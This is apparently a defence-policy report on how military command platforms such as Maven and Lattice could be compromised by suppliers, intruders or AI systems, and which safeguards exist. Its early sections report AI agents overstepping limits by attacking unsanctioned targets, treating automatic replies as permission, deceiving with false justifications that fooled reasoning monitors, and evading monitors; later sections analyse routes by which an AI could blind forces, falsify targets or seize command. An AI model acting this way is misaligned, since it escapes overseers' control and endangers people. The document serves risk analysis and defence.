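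In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave and added a sentence to its instructions saying that everything not listed was off limits. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A supplier should give its agents instructions like these, but an attack rate of 8 per cent is still far too high for an agent that can change military software.

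Asking for permission was a weak safeguard. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for approval of a particular action in 82 per cent of runs. It always got an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as permission. A supplier that let its agents work overnight with a similar automatic reply could wrongly think a person was in charge.

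A supplier also cannot rely on asking a model what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident and added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When they questioned Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm someone and was not allowed, but it kept attacking when they let it continue its task. Even after they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though for some the result depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

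Mythos 5 often justified its actions with poor reasoning, such as claiming without good evidence that its target was simulated. This is a problem for AI monitors that read a model's reasoning to look for bad intentions. Anthropic had found in its own incident that such a monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the false justification made the actions look acceptable.

### How much weight the tests can bear

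The simulations may exaggerate what the models would do in real life, because a model that treats its surroundings as fake has less reason to hold back. In 89 per cent of the November runs, Astra stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. Souly and colleagues accept that this may have caused some of its attacks, but point out that Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

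The tests may also understate the risk from other models. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models were better behaved or just better at recognising a test. A military buyer who relied on such a test would have the same difficulty.

OpenAI disputes the impression that Astra is worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports in its safety overview that Astra broke security and safety rules less readily across its alignment evaluations. Both findings could be right, because AISI measured one type of attack in scenarios designed to provoke it, while OpenAI used a wider set of evaluations. However, OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it also found that Astra could evade the monitors that read its reasoning when researchers told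 it to try.

The safeguards that AISI removed would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. A supplier that used the models as OpenAI or Anthropic normally sells them would have that protection. But a defence supplier might legitimately ask for fewer restrictions, for example to test its own software for weaknesses, and would then be working in conditions closer to AISI's.

The tasks were also unusual, because AISI and the AI companies had asked these agents to break into computers. The agents then chose targets they were not supposed to touch. An agent asked to correct the ranking of launchers has no similar reason to attack anyone, but it might still take a smaller shortcut, such as switching off a test that its code keeps failing. In command software, that could let a dangerous fault through.

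Even a low rate could matter to a company that uses many agents. In AISI's test, Mythos 5.1 attempted something harmful in 0.3 per cent of its tasks. At that rate, 1,000 tasks would produce about three attempts. The rate in ordinary programming is probably much lower, but nobody has published a measurement for a defence supplier.

In all these cases, the agents seem to have been trying to finish their assigned task. Nothing published suggests that they were following a long-term plan or secretly serving someone else. The 2026 incidents show that agents will break rules and deceive people when it helps with the task at hand. Misusing a command platform at a chosen moment would be harder, because a system would have to behave well for months while it waited.

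None of the known incidents involved a military supplier's release process. Companies or evaluators eventually found all of them, but this is limited reassurance because the record cannot include undiscovered intrusions. Anthropic searched its own evaluations thoroughly, but there is no comparable public search of the coding agents that defence suppliers use.

### Breaking into a supplier from outside

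An AI system could also reach a supplier's software from outside, by breaking into the company's network. In December 2026, AISI published the results of a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained control of the network's research systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took about 15 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

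At that price, a small group could afford many attempts against many companies. The smaller companies that contribute to NGC2 presumably have fewer people defending their networks than Palantir or Anduril do.

But Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run supplier would be. It had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and one of the standard Windows defences. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned that it did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

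An intruder inside a supplier's network would still have to alter the software undetected, and Zero Energy did not test that. It is also unclear how an attempt would fare against Palantir's or Anduril's real defences, since neither company has published results from such a test with a current model.

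## Would control of the command software give control of armed force?

An attacker who controlled the command software could do great damage through an army, but with today's platforms could not take command of one. The attacker might be a person or an AI system, and might control the supplier's releases or the running platform. The attacker could try to blind forces, show them a false picture, direct uncrewed weapons, or issue orders that people obey. Blinding an army needs nobody's help, but commanding one needs thousands of people to cooperate, often for weeks.

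### Blinding forces

Blinding is the easiest of the four. The attacker could shut the platform down or corrupt its data until nobody trusted it, without needing any soldier to act.

Losing the command software would seriously reduce a military's capability but not eliminate it. Aalok Mehta of CSIS described Maven as "essentially an overlay" on sensor data, intelligence and imagery, according to Al-Monitor (2026). If the overlay failed, the satellites and radars that supply its data would keep working. A headquarters could go back to reading each source separately if it still had the older systems and people who could use them.

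A less noticeable attack would hide only a few things. If the software left one column of enemy tanks off the map, the screen would still appear to staff to be working normally. In a coup, the attacker could hide the plotters' movements from units loyal to the government.

However, disabling an army's command systems only stops it from using force. Russia could benefit from the attack on Viasat's modems because its own army was crossing the Ukrainian border that morning. An AI system without forces of its own would gain little except time, unless it was helping a state or faction that had forces.

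### Showing forces a false picture

Maven's three core functions are generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage after a strike, according to Defense One (2026). An attacker who controlled all three could label a hospital as an enemy headquarters, recommend a bomb for it and then report that the strike had destroyed a headquarters. The false report matters because staff would normally discover the mistake during damage assessment.

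The software also influences how units attack. In the war with Iran, Maven suggested courses of action that included the direction of attack and the munitions to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

People still have to validate the label, choose the target and order the strike. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision to engage. Their role is a real barrier to controlling armed force through the software, but they judge the target largely by what the system shows them.

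An American mistake early in the war shows how human approval can fail. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, US forces struck an Iranian girls' school they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the data, and it is unclear whether the label came from MSS. But the people who approved the strike did not catch a wrong label that looked ordinary, and an attacker would try to make false labels look just as ordinary. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in that war, so falsifying one target in a hundred would have misdirected three or four strikes a day.

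Deceiving commanders through their software would be hard to keep up, because the false picture would have to agree with what pilots see, what allies report and what civilians post online. Each bad strike would also give investigators another case to compare. Starting a war this way would be harder than redirecting violence that a government has already decided on. A headquarters in peacetime isn't processing hundreds of targets a day, so a sudden recommendation to bomb something would get much more attention. A false warning of an incoming attack is the worrying exception, because leaders might have only minutes to check it.

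### Directing uncrewed weapons

MSS mostly sends work to units staffed by people. Lattice is different because Anduril also makes weapons that use it. DroneXL, a news site about drones, describes four of Anduril's products and how they connect to Lattice.

| Product | What it does | Link to Lattice | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt-M | Attack drone that fits in a backpack, with a range of about 12.5 miles | Runs entirely on it | Unpack and launch it, then make four decisions |
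| Anvil | Interceptor that rams small drones at up to almost 200 mph; one version carries explosives | Receives target information from it | Supervise, with one operator handling several threats |
| Barracuda | Family of cruise missiles | Runs on it | Load and launch them from aircraft, ships or helicopters |
| Ghost X | Reconnaissance drone with a flight time of 75 minutes | Links several drones into a swarm | Launch it and act on what it finds |

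The Bolt-M's operator decides where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike. These decisions reach the drone through Lattice, so a tampered version of Lattice might make the drone strike without the operator's command, or strike a target the operator didn't choose. A physical safety switch that software can't override would prevent a strike without the operator's command, but it is unclear whether the Bolt-M has one.

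Even so, the attacker would control only weapons that somebody had already prepared. A Marine has to take a Bolt-M out of its backpack and launch it, and it then flies for about 40 minutes. The Marine Corps has ordered just over 600, with warheads of up to 3 pounds each. Together the warheads would weigh at most about 1,800 pounds, less than one of the large bombs that a fighter carries. Small warheads can still kill many people if they are accurate, but these are a tiny part of American firepower, and almost all the rest needs a crew.

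Anvil interceptors need less help to act because they are kept ready at a base. An attacker could launch them at friendly drones, but would probably do more harm by holding them back during an enemy raid.

The main American rules on such weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise targets, but engages only those an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular formation of tanks, for example, but not a general class such as "tanks of this model". By this definition, a Bolt-M that follows its operator's four decisions appears to be semi-autonomous.

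The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and allows fully autonomous weapons if three senior officials approve them before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive that review in urgent cases. These rules are looser than a Pentagon official implied in telling NOTUS that, under the directive, a human has always been in the loop.

Some autonomous weapons don't need the review, including those that defend a base or a crewed vehicle from sudden attack, as long as an operator supervises them and they engage objects and not people. Anvil presumably fits this exemption, so counter-drone defence, where the Pentagon has made Lattice its common platform, is one of the areas where the directive restricts software least.

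The directive also requires protection against tampering, and developers must retest software after changes to make sure that critical safety features still work. This rule is sensible, but it depends on the same rushed testers who do the other checks. The directive doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons, and Just Security, an online forum on national security law, notes that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. A command platform such as MSS may fall outside the directive, even though its recommendations affect what the weapons strike.

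### Issuing orders that people obey

Command platforms already carry orders to fire. In a December 2025 test at Fort Carson, Colorado, the 4th Infantry Division's headquarters sent fire missions through NGC2 to a platoon of towed guns, The Washington Times (2025) reports. The crews fired, but some orders failed because the program that calculates artillery missions couldn't yet handle them.

An attacker who controlled the data layer could send a false fire mission in the same form as a real one. Artillery crews would be easier to deceive than pilots, because they usually can't see their targets and rely on the coordinates they receive. A person still has to load and fire the gun, but a crew in battle has little reason to question a mission that looks routine.

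Staff also have less time to question what the software shows. Before NGC2, a decision to strike could take up to 20 minutes while staff checked that the airspace was clear, friendly soldiers were safe and a weapon was ready. An officer in the division said this had fallen "from minutes to, right now, seconds". The faster process may be just as careful when the data is right. But if an attacker had removed friendly soldiers from the map, the software could report that the area was clear, and staff would not have made the radio checks that could reveal the error.

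Someone who stole one soldier's access might be able to send a single false order. Axios reported that Anduril and the other suppliers changed the tablets so that soldiers log in only once, after complaints about typing long passwords in combat gloves. Other security checks continue in the background, but someone who picked up an unlocked tablet might pass for its owner for a while.

Soldiers are much less likely to believe a false order the further it is from their ordinary work. A gun crew in a war zone might fire at a false grid reference, but it would ask questions if an order to shell an American city appeared on its screen. A battalion ordered to surround the legislature would want to hear from its commander. Soldiers also have phones, families and access to the news. To hold power through false orders, an attacker would have to keep thousands of people convinced while their real commanders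 were trying to reach them.

That difference separates sabotage from a takeover. A false order can do its harm in a minute, but political control requires obedience that lasts.

### Obstacles outside the software

People can reject a machine's output. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm false, partly because ground radars had not confirmed it. A targeting team that gets all its data through one platform and has seconds to decide may lack the second source and the few minutes to think that Petrov had.

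While soldiers are disconnected, as some were in the July 2026 trial, the attacker can't send them false orders or see what they are doing. However, tampered code already on their computers would keep running. Lattice can also pass data between nearby units when long-distance links are poor, so a group of vehicles could keep sharing false information.

Voice radio and paper are the oldest fallbacks. During the July trial, some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup to their tablets because they were still learning to use the new equipment. At Fort Carson, a first sergeant kept a whole unit's supply status on a piece of cardboard from a ration pack, and soldiers often write grid coordinates on their vehicle windows in marker pen. Anduril's Zach Kramer presented such habits as a problem, since NGC2 can't use data that is "locked up on a piece of paper in a soldier's vest". He is right that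 paper is less efficient, but a software update can't change what is written on it.

Radio is a less certain fallback than paper. AI can imitate a commander's voice, so soldiers need a way to check who is speaking, such as paper code tables. The radio also has to work without the command platform. NGC2 has applications for radio communications, and the Army is issuing units new digital radios with it. If a radio needs the shared software to make a call, a unit that loses the software could lose radio contact too.

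US nuclear weapons have a separate chain of command, and only the president can order their use. The order goes out as a coded message over dedicated communications, crews check the codes against copies they hold, and no one can launch alone. There appears to be no public evidence that MSS or Lattice can send such an order. An attacker who controlled both platforms would still lack the codes and the crews' cooperation.

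The separation is weaker for information than for orders. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, uses MSS, so a false picture of a conventional war could reach the people who advise the president on nuclear weapons. Dedicated satellites and radars, however, warn of a missile attack, and officers check whether the two agree. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, according to NOTUS. People would still make that decision, but they could be relying on bad information.

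An attacker who captured Palantir or Anduril would not directly control the Navy's Aegis or the Army's missile-defence command system, which come from other companies. Allies that bought MSS might share its faults, but France and Ukraine also have systems of their own. An AI system trying to rule through the American military would also have to deal with every other military. Russia and China don't depend on American suppliers, and either could attack a United States whose army had stopped trusting its computers.

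Finally, armed forces need fuel, ammunition and repairs. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* found that operations in 2026 had exposed the "insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks", and an attacker would face the same shortage. MSS is spreading into logistics, so an attacker could use it to send supplies to the wrong place or hide how many shells a unit had left. But changing a record would not produce more shells, and people would still have to drive the fuel trucks and repair the engines. These needs limit a long campaign much more than a single day of sabotage.

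### Multiplying the obstacles

People often judge an unlikely event by listing everything that has to go right and multiplying the chances. Suppose that an attacker can take lasting control of part of an army only by doing five things:

1. Gain control of the supplier's release system.
2. Get a tampered version past the government's checks.
3. Keep it hidden until the chosen moment.
4. Make soldiers accept its picture and orders.
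5. Keep the captured units supplied.

Suppose also that each has a 30 per cent chance of success. The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured these chances. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent, about one in 400.

But the conditions are probably linked. An attacker who controls the release system can study the government's checks, learn which versions passed and choose when each installation gets an update. The attacker may also be able to alter the logs that would reveal the attack. If success at the first step raises each of the other four chances to 70 per cent, the chance of meeting all five conditions is 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or about 7 per cent. That is about 30 times the figure for independent conditions, even though all five must still be met and the first is as hard as before.

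| Illustrative assumption | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| Each has an independent 30% chance | 0.24% |
| The first raises the other four to 70% | About 7% |
| The first raises the next three to 70%, but supply stays at 30% | About 3% |
| The first alerts defenders, and the other four fall to 15% | About 0.015% |

The third assumption seems more realistic than the second, since controlling a release system does little to produce fuel. Under the fourth, links between the conditions can also help defenders. If the break-in sets off an alarm, officials may freeze updates, warn commanders and tell units to confirm orders by voice, which makes every later step harder for the attacker.

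The answer depends more on whether the supplier can detect a break-in after the first obstacle fails than on how many obstacles there are. The low estimates are reasonable if the supplier can detect it, but far too low if the attacker also controls the means of detection.

The list of five conditions can also mislead because it describes only one route, and an attacker might have several. Three independent routes with a 7 per cent chance each would give about a 20 per cent chance that at least one works. But this calculation assumes that somebody is trying, and the chance of that is also unknown. All five conditions are needed only for lasting control, and an attacker who wanted to blind an army for a day would need just the first three.

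### Whether one platform helps the attacker or the defender

The first argument against a single platform is that an attacker would have less to learn. To take over 17 separate command systems, it would need to understand 17 programs, find a way into each and coordinate the results. If the applications share one data layer, it can concentrate on that layer, and a successful attack reaches every application above it. The earlier comparison of one supplier with five shows how much this can raise the chance of a total loss.

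A single platform would also give the attacker a good view of the battlefield. To misuse an army, the attacker has to know where the units are, what they can do and who is expecting orders, and command platforms are built to gather this information. If the army used several separate systems, an intruder in one of them might see how much ammunition the artillery had but not where the aircraft were.

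The older arrangement had another, unintended protection, because people moved detections from one system to the next by hand and each had a chance to notice that something was wrong. They were slow and made mistakes, but an attacker had to get a false target past several people looking at different screens.

The opposing argument is that a single platform would constrain a hostile AI. An AI system can use force only by sending instructions to people or machines. If all those instructions go through one data layer, defenders can monitor them in one place. They can record each order and the account that sent it, compare the platform's picture with the original sensor feeds, and limit what any AI agent may do. If they find tampering, they can recall the compromised software version from every installation. The automatic quarantine of a suspicious application during recent NGC2 testing was a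 small example of this. Perhaps nobody would have been monitoring the same application on an old, separate system.

A patchwork of separate systems slows intruders but also hides them. The systems may record activity in different formats or not at all, so an AI system that acted a little in each might never do enough in any one to raise an alarm. The testers GAO described in 2018 mostly went unnoticed in weapons that were separate from one another. Getting into every system might take an attacker longer, but old systems can stay unpatched for years, which might give it enough time.

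The break-ins of 2026 suggested that people working with a patchwork of 17 systems can't correlate the records as fast as a group of AI agents can act. A single platform at least gives an automated defence the data it needs to keep up.

The argument for a single platform is good, but it assumes that the defenders control the monitoring. If the captured supplier also runs the logs, the attacker could delete the evidence, and a single clean record would be more misleading than 17 messy ones. The Army's NGC2 prototype of September 2025 kept no log of its users' actions, so it carried the risk of centralisation but lacked central monitoring, one of the main benefits.

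The balance also differs among the four results. For blinding, a single platform is clearly worse, because a shutdown works even if defenders notice it immediately. For a false picture, a single platform could be better or worse, because one source of error reaches more people but a check against the raw sensor data can expose it everywhere. Centralisation hampers an AI most when it seeks lasting control through orders. On a well-monitored platform, the AI would have to keep using a channel that others were recording, perhaps for months, and a single discovery could end the attempt.

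### What could shift the balance

The spread of uncrewed weapons matters most, because it reduces the number of people whose cooperation an attacker needs. Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. On 30 September 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to bring many more such weapons into the American forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

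The funding is less certain than the deadline, because the administration's $53.6 billion request to expand drone production is in a separate budget package that Congress may not pass. The Senate's regular spending bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Even a large order would not necessarily help someone who took control of Anduril, because many of the drones may come from other companies and run on other software. The danger would grow if all the drones received orders through Anduril's Lattice software. It would grow further if they were kept armed in launchers, because an attacker would no longer need a person to unpack them.

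The number of people involved in targeting is also falling. Major General Patrick Ellis of the 4th Infantry Division said that NGC2 would "put the commander back in command and control" by removing layers of staff. Smaller headquarters are harder for an enemy to find, which may save many lives. But removing officers from the process also leaves fewer people who might question a target such as a school. The published staffing figures are too weak to show how far the number has fallen.

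Manual skills will fade as the software improves. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reports that III Armored Corps in Texas is the first unit to give up an older network for NGC2 under the Army's new fielding process. Ellis had already said that he would leave his division's older systems behind for the July trial. Once soldiers know their tablets well, the whiteboards may disappear too, unless commanders make units practise without the software.

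Changes to the rules could strengthen or weaken human control of weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 by early September. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgment, and warned of danger to American troops and allies (Gallego 2026). Michael Horowitz, who led work on the current version under President Biden, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

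The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would put part of the directive into law. It would require systems that let commanders "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft doesn't define how much judgment is enough. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day from one screen might satisfy such a law and still have no way to notice that someone had changed what the screen shows.

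## Which safeguards would limit what one supplier can do, and which are in place?

The US military has rules on open design and is starting to use suppliers' lists of the components in their software. There is little public evidence that it approves every release of its command software, rebuilds the software from source or practises fighting without it. These last three steps matter most when the supplier itself is the problem, because they don't rely on its staff and tools.

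In the table, "supplier's choice" means that a company deliberately withholds or restricts its product.

| Safeguard | Dangers it addresses | Public evidence that it is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Open interfaces | Supplier's choice | Required by law, unevenly applied |
| Government-owned data and interfaces | Supplier's choice | Claimed for MSS, unclear for NGC2 |
| Code escrow | Supplier's choice | None for MSS or Lattice |
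| Funded second supplier | Supplier's choice; all four if its system is ready to use | The Army chose one NGC2 data layer in June 2026 |
| Customer approval of each release | Accident, intruder, AI-run supplier | Applied to Claude, unclear for MSS and Lattice |
| Independent rebuilding from source | Intruder in the build system | None for MSS or Lattice |
| Component lists | Accidental use of flawed components | Part of the Pentagon's Software Fast Track |
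| Binary analysis | Intruder, AI-run supplier | The Army has a tool, but its use on MSS or NGC2 is unclear |
| Delayed updates | Accident, intruder | Available to customers in Apollo |
| Exercises without the platform | All four | No published requirement |
| Locally held versions | Accident, intruder, supplier's choice | Possible on isolated networks |
| Weapon limits that updates can't change | Accident, intruder, AI-run supplier | Unclear |

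### Open interfaces

Under the Modular Open Systems Approach (MOSA), the Pentagon builds systems from separate modules that connect through published interfaces. If a mapping program uses these interfaces, the military can replace it without redesigning everything around it. This helps when a supplier raises its price, refuses to allow a particular use or goes out of business. Being able to replace modules does little to stop an intruder, and open interfaces need their own security planning.

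Major programmes have had to follow the modular open systems approach (MOSA) since January 2019, and other Pentagon purchases since January 2021. An official at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) said in 2026 that few programmes do so, according to Defense Daily's *MOSA Implementation By Pentagon Lagging, GAO Official Says*. However, 14 of the 20 programmes reviewed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) reported using the approach. That count relies on the programmes' own descriptions and includes any that used MOSA to at least some extent.

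The programmes that didn't use it complained that it added cost and design time. None of the 20 had formally compared its costs with its benefits, because Pentagon policy doesn't explicitly require it. Officials under pressure to cut this year's costs have little reason to pay for savings that may come ten years later.

GAO made 14 recommendations on the modular open systems approach (MOSA), and the Pentagon agreed with all of them. By August 2026 it had carried out three, each by issuing or updating a guide. The Army and the Air Force expect to finish most of theirs by March 2027. The Navy has no dedicated funding for MOSA across the department.

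In June 2026, a Pentagon representative told GAO that the department planned to stop setting MOSA requirements in policy. Instead, its leaders would say they expect every programme to use the approach, and specialists would settle the details. The specialists may well design better interfaces than a policy office would, but a programme manager who is short of time can ignore an expectation more easily than a rule. GAO had already found that the policy did not explain how MOSA applies to programmes that aim to finish a prototype or field a system within five years, and new command software is often developed on a similarly short schedule.

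### Why an open interface does not make the data layer replaceable

The Army described Lattice as both "proprietary" and "open-architecture" when it announced its $20 billion contract with Anduril, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Nabs $20 Billion Army Award For Enterprise-Wide Counter-Drone Solutions*. Lattice can be both because other programs can exchange data with it through a defined interface, while Anduril still owns the code that handles the data.

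If a radar and a camera detect the same drone half a second apart, one data layer might wait for both sensors and then report a single track. A company might unknowingly design its application for launching interceptors around that delay. A rival layer could accept the same messages and comply with the same published interface, but report each sensor's track immediately. With that layer, the application would briefly register two drones and might launch two interceptors.

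A replacement layer would also need the stored data, the rules on who may see what, the settings units have built up, and engineers who can keep it running in a war. The Army would have to check every application against the new layer, because each depends on the old one in a slightly different way.

The Army has a good opportunity to measure how hard it is to switch suppliers, since Anduril's layer is replacing Lockheed Martin's at the 25th Infantry Division. It could publish how many applications needed changes and how long each change took. If most changes took a day or two, the worry about dependence would look exaggerated.

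### Data rights in the 2027 defence bill

A government that owns the interfaces can stop a supplier from changing them to shut out a rival. The Marine Corps says the Pentagon owns the data and interfaces of MSS, but the Army has not named an owner for those of NGC2. Section 1637 of this year's defence legislation would protect government data from unauthorised disclosure and keep companies from training commercial models on it, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence journal.

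Owning an interface does not give the owner a right to the code behind it. Congress may use the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, to change who has that right. Most of the debate is about a "right to repair", the military's ability to fix equipment without going back to the manufacturer, but the main proposals also cover software.

Maggie Goodlander, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, proposed in the House to make "government-purpose rights" the default. These rights let the government use software for its own work and share it with another company working for the government, but that company can't sell it commercially. Under *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Goodlander, 2026), a supplier that wanted tighter restrictions would have to list each item and document that private money had paid for it. Without that evidence, the government would get the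 broader rights automatically.

The change would probably have a limited effect on command software. It would apply only to new competitions and awards, not to existing contracts. Palantir could probably keep its restrictions on the core platform, much of which it built with private money before MSS existed. The default also covers only what a supplier delivers. If a contract requires a finished program but not its source code, the government could give the program to a rival company, but the rival would struggle to maintain it.

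The Senate committee's version also covers only contracts for "noncommercial products", according to Defense Daily. Palantir sells its platform to businesses, and the Army describes what it is buying from Anduril as "commercial solutions" in its announcement, so both companies would have a good argument that the Senate's default didn't apply to them. The reform would help most with code that the government pays for in future, such as connections written specially for NGC2, provided that the Army orders the source code.

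The Senate committee also wants to penalise contractors that falsely claim restrictions and to let the military hire other companies for repairs in wartime, according to *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY2027 NDAA with Military Right-To-Repair Provisions* from IPO, an association of intellectual-property owners. The wartime provision could help if a supplier failed during a conflict, although a new company would need months to learn the code.

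Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, opposed the Goodlander amendment. According to Federal News Network's *HASC advances right to repair proposal, industry pushes back* (2026), he argued that it would make companies choose between their intellectual property and Pentagon work, and that those that stayed would charge more. He preferred Section 842 of his own draft, which would set up mediation for disputes over data. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the committee, called that section "a loophole with a help desk". She also said that GAO had looked for cases of the government compromising a contractor's intellectual property and found none.

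Rogers's objection has some force for a small company whose whole value lies in one program, but less for a supplier that already depends on Pentagon money. Robertson (2026) reports in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* that some legal scholars think the provisions would still protect patents and trade secrets. Fox News cites GAO reviews which found that contractors' exclusive control of repair information forced the military into expensive long-term support, and that getting the data earlier could have lowered costs, including those of software fixes.

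Each side also claims the Army's support. Goodlander said every service secretary who had come before the committee backed her effort, while Rogers said the Army had endorsed his. The Army might accept either. Its under secretary, Michael Obadal, had said in March that its request to Congress had to be "very narrow", according to Defense Daily's *Army Taking ‘More Refined’ Approach On Push For Right To Repair Reforms*. Warren and Sheehy (2026), the senators behind an earlier repair bill, list the White House and the secretary of war among the supporters.

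Neither version was law in early December 2026. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but the Senate bill never reached the floor after a 50–46 vote fell short, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors government spending. While negotiators worked on a joint text, Rogers doubted that it would include major repair reforms (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*). On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune started the process for a Senate vote on a package that might combine the NDAA with government funding, which was due to run out on 11 December. He said the text might come out that weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*).

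The previous year's negotiations suggest the reform could fail. Both chambers had included repair provisions in their 2026 bills, and Pentagon officials supported them, but negotiators removed most of the language, Defense Daily reported. Industry groups had spent tens of millions of dollars lobbying against it, according to Federal News Network.

### Code escrow and a second supplier

In a code escrow, the supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company. The customer receives the code if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier going bankrupt or refusing to maintain the product. The supplier keeps its trade secrets until then, which makes escrow easier to negotiate than full data rights.

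Code escrow is cheap, but the deposit is useful only if somebody keeps it current and can build a working program from it. A supplier that releases new versions weekly but deposits its code every three months could leave the customer about 12 versions behind. The deposit should include the build tools and instructions, and government engineers should test it at least once a year. Neither Palantir nor Anduril appears to have announced an escrow agreement for its command software. An oversight committee could reasonably ask for one now, while relations with the suppliers are good.

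Even with the source code, the Pentagon would need people who understand it. Toh and Mullins argue that the government should rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain key parts of its AI systems, starting with the data, and accept the upfront cost. They don't propose giving up commercial software. Their argument persuasively supports having a small expert team, because almost every safeguard against a supplier needs engineers who don't work for it.

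A funded second supplier would bring such engineers and its own product. The Army had two suppliers for the NGC2 data layer until June 2026, when it chose Anduril's version. It could pay Lockheed or another company to keep a rival layer running at one division. Five per cent of the 2027 request for the programme that funds MSS would provide about $100 million for this, roughly the value of Anduril's first NGC2 contract. That is a lot to spend on a system the Army might never need, but it is small compared with the damage from losing the main system in a war.

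Officials would object that a second layer brings back the incompatible systems that NGC2 is replacing. Limiting the second layer to one division would reduce that problem. Second suppliers are also easy to cut, which is a bigger difficulty. Congress paid for an alternative F-35 engine for years, but the Pentagon ended the project in 2011 to save money. Pratt & Whitney is now the only supplier of F-35 engines.

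### Customer approval of releases

A digital signature is a code that lets a computer confirm who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. If every update to MSS needed signatures from both Palantir and the military, an intruder who controlled only Palantir's release system could not install anything. The same would be true of an AI system that had taken over the company's coding and release work.

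The Pentagon required new versions of Claude to pass its own tests before it used them in operations. It is unclear whether it checks releases of Palantir's Maven Smart System or Anduril's Lattice in the same way, because a continuous authority to operate would let many of them go live without separate approval.

Requiring the military's signature on software updates would help only if military staff held the signing key. The requirement would also have to cover recalls, emergency commands and changes to settings, since an attacker blocked from sending an update would try those next. It can stop a supplier from sending an update that limits the product, but it can't make an unwilling supplier keep working.

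The main difficulty with requiring a second signature is staffing. An officer who signs 50 releases a day without testing them adds delay and a false sense of safety. Garrett Shoemaker, who directs the Army's software centre at Aberdeen Proving Ground, said in June 2026 that security has to become "much quicker" and use automation and AI (Hochenberg, 2026, *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum*). He is right that people can't check modern software by hand. But if the Army's automated reviewer runs on the same AI model that wrote the supplier's code, the second signature may not be very independent.

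### Independent checks on the code

Before signing, the military could compile the supplier's source code on its own computers and compare the result with the package the supplier wants to install. If the two differ, someone may have altered the supplier's build system, as happened at SolarWinds. SolarWinds now compares builds from three environments, but it runs all three. A rebuild on the customer's machines would still work if an intruder controlled the whole company.

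The supplier first has to make its builds repeatable, so that the same source always produces the same file. Ordinary builds often produce different files, for example because they record the time they ran. The supplier also has to show the customer its source code, which brings back the argument over data rights. Like SolarWinds' own comparison, a rebuild can't catch harmful code that is already in the source.

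Component lists are a cheaper but more limited safeguard. They name each piece of outside software in a product, with its version number, so when someone finds a flaw like the one in Log4j, officials can immediately see which systems have it. They don't reveal custom harmful code written by the supplier or an intruder.

Binary analysis looks for malicious code in the finished program, without needing the source code. Analysing one file by hand can take weeks. The Army's software centre has built a tool called Dyadikos that uses machine learning to do a first pass in minutes, Hochenberg reports. Its developers showed it in June 2026 at a forum that drew people from 70 government agencies. They hope it will also explain why a file looks malicious, so people have less to review.

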